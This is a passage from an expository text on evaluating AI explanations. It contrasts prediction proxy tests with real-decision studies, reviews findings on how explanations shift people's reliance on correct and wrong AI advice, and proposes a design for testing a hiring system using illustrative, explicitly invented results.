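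The prediction test also had a weakness, because people could score about 75% by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answer. They could see the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants averaged 64%. On the meals with incorrect explanations, they scored 40% with examples and 41% with lists. A better prediction test might have detected a difference between the two kinds of explanation, so the tie doesn't show that prediction tests in general would miss it.

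The experiments differed in more than the task. People earned $2 for predicting and $5 for deciding, and the explanations in the decision task also stated the AI's answer. These differences may have contributed to the reversal in trust.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other systems. The researchers simulated the AI and used a single, familiar subject with little at stake. A person who sees sweet potato fries offered as a match for churros can tell something has gone wrong, but a real system may give a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

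Even the benefit of having explanations is uncertain. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answers (p = .02). The significance test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which probably makes the p-value too small. People with explanations also did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer, which would have scored 75%.

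### Understanding and decisions in the same people

Later studies have measured both understanding and decisions in the same people, though few of them tested understanding by prediction. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants decided each case alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The advice was right in seven of the ten cases. One group saw only the advice, and four groups could also explore explanations, either on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots.

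When people decide twice, researchers can see whether the advice changed anything. If a manager and a system both say yes from the start, her final yes is no evidence that she relied on the system. He and colleagues therefore used two scores that count only cases of initial disagreement. The first is how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice. The second is how often people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice. Suppose the manager starts out wrong on five files where the advice is right, and switches on four. She also starts out right on four files where the advice is wrong, but keeps her answer on only one. Her scores are 80% and 25%, so she gains from good advice but is usually misled by bad advice.

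He and colleagues compared these scores with a measure of people's understanding of the AI and with their own ratings of it. The table gives the correlations.

| | Measured understanding | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | .33 | .05 |
| Switching to correct advice | .27 | .10 |
| Keeping a correct answer against wrong advice | −.30 | −.29 |

People with higher measured understanding made more accurate decisions, which is more encouraging than the result of the food study. But they were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so the gain in accuracy may depend on the AI giving good advice most of the time. People who rated their own understanding higher were also more likely to accept bad advice, but self-rated understanding had almost no link with accuracy.

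The measure of understanding may explain part of this pattern. People named the three facts that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored how well these matched the facts that most influenced the AI's advice. Someone who knew exactly how the AI worked would have scored badly if they disagreed with it. People who judged applicants much as the AI did would have scored well without knowing anything about it, and they would naturally have agreed with its advice. The correlation of .33 is therefore weak evidence that understanding the AI improved anyone's decisions.

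People who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept a correct answer when given wrong advice only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for people with the dashboard and 57% for people with advice alone. Among the groups given explanations, they also had the lowest measured understanding. But their overall accuracy was 63%, about the same as the 62% for people with advice alone. The researchers added this group after the others, so its members may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

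Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the gap between felt understanding and good decisions depended on the task. They gave each person ten problems, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Groups of 20 people saw the AI's answers alone or with extra information. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations rated their understanding 4.10 out of 5 on average but corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers. People who saw how probable the AI considered each option rated their understanding similarly, at 4.21, but corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction among the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and different AI models supplied the advice, so some of the wrong answers may have been harder to recognize.

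On logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, people with the language model's explanations gave the highest ratings and did best. They got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers, and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5%. This is plausibly because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. The published test statistics for accuracy and for correcting mistakes are identical, which suggests a copying error, so the strength of the evidence on corrections is unclear. Cohen and colleagues also asked people how well they understood but did not test them, so their results show only how well people felt they understood.

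Two other studies of language models found gaps as well:

- Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a planted error in some of the texts. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in a simple sequence of steps. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning.
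- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

Lim and colleagues also tested what they call structural understanding, by which they mean knowing what each step in the text does and how the steps depend on one another. They do not treat the text as a faithful record of what happens inside the model, so someone could do well on this test without knowing anything about how GPT-5 works internally.

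The gap between how well people think they understand and how well they decide has also appeared with language models, in some tasks but not all. The evidence on tested understanding is thinner. A study by He and colleagues found a positive link between tested understanding and accuracy, but its measure partly reflects agreement with the AI. None of these four studies had people both predict a system's answers and make decisions with its help, as the food study did.

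### Prediction as a first test

Baer and colleagues accept that success on a proxy task may not improve decisions, but they still think prediction is worth testing first. They call it "a minimal requirement", because if an explanation can't help people predict what an AI will do in a controlled setting where they have no other knowledge to rely on, it is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. Testing prediction first is a reasonable way to save money. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people whose heat maps were 55% correct predicted little better than chance, so a company would have little reason to try those heat maps on real decisions.

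However, an explanation that fails a prediction test can still improve a decision. Suppose the hiring system shows the manager only that it counted two years of experience for April. The manager knows April has worked for three years, so she can correct the mistake even if she doesn't know how the system uses the number and couldn't predict anyone's rank.

Being able to predict the system is a minimum requirement for a manager who has to know in advance which files it will get wrong, but not for one who reads every file and checks the system's work. Researchers should therefore reject an explanation because of a low prediction score only if the explanation is meant to help people anticipate the system. A high score justifies going on to a test with real decisions, but the apartment experiments show that it can't replace that test.

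The real task also depends on whether people will decide alone or with the AI. Shymanski and colleagues meant their pension explanations to teach people to decide for themselves, so they did not measure how well people and an AI performed together. A test without the AI's help suits that purpose. An employer whose managers will always have the system available needs to test decisions made with it.

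### Choosing a real-task measure

A study of real decisions can go wrong in its details. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), which tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, criticizes earlier studies for using scores that did not reflect the purpose of the work, or for not separating the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. For the hiring system, a researcher could proceed as follows:

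1. Give managers the decision they make at work, such as whether to interview an applicant, with the usual information and time limit. Let them choose whether to read the explanation.
2. Use files for which the right decision is known, and include enough system errors to score separately. The errors should include both unsuitable applicants it recommends and suitable ones it rejects.
3. Randomly assign managers to work without the system, with its answers alone, or with its answers and explanations.
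4. Count how often managers accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.
5. Test their understanding after they have made all their decisions, so that the questions don't draw attention to the system beforehand.

The table shows invented results for 20 files with yes-or-no decisions. The system is right on 14 files and wrong on 6.

| Group | Right on the 14 files the system gets right | Right on the 6 files the system gets wrong | Total |
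|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Answers alone | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Answers and explanations | 13 | 1 | 14 |

The explanations did not change managers' total score, but they made managers accept more advice, both correct and wrong. With answers alone, managers accepted 11 of 14 correct recommendations (79%) and 3 of 6 wrong ones (50%). With explanations, they accepted 13 of 14 correct recommendations (93%) and 5 of 6 wrong ones (83%).

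Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs. If it is right 90% of the time at work and managers behave as they did in the study, they will make 76% of decisions correctly with answers alone (0.9 × 11/14 + 0.1 × 3/6) and 85% with explanations. If it is right only half the time, the figures are 64% and 55%. The employer also has to weigh the two kinds of hiring mistake, since turning away a good applicant may be worse than holding an unnecessary interview.

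Comparison with the group without the system shows whether its advice does harm. Here managers got four of the six difficult files right by themselves, but only three with the system's answers and one with explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found similar harm when their model priced a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment much too high. People with the model made larger errors on it than people without the model (p < .001), although the model had helped them with ordinary apartments.

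When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery only if the person chose the correct solution, so their scores also measure skill at the puzzles. A researcher can record separately how often people rejected the wrong answer and how often they replaced it with the right one.

When a decision is a number, such as a salary or a price, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved toward the advice divided by how far from it they started. Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a model's price of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved $100,000 out of a possible $200,000, a weight of 0.5. A higher weight is better only if the advice is better than the first estimate, so researchers should calculate it separately for good and bad advice. *From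 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of decisions made with AI, lists weight of advice alongside the two disagreement scores that He and colleagues used.

All three of these measures require people to decide before they see the advice, which can change how they use it. For example, the harm from seeing the apartment model's formula did not appear when people had estimated every price first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made their best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer. If managers will see the system's answer immediately at work, the main groups in the study should too. The researcher can have a separate group decide both before and after seeing the advice, to show how often it changes their minds.
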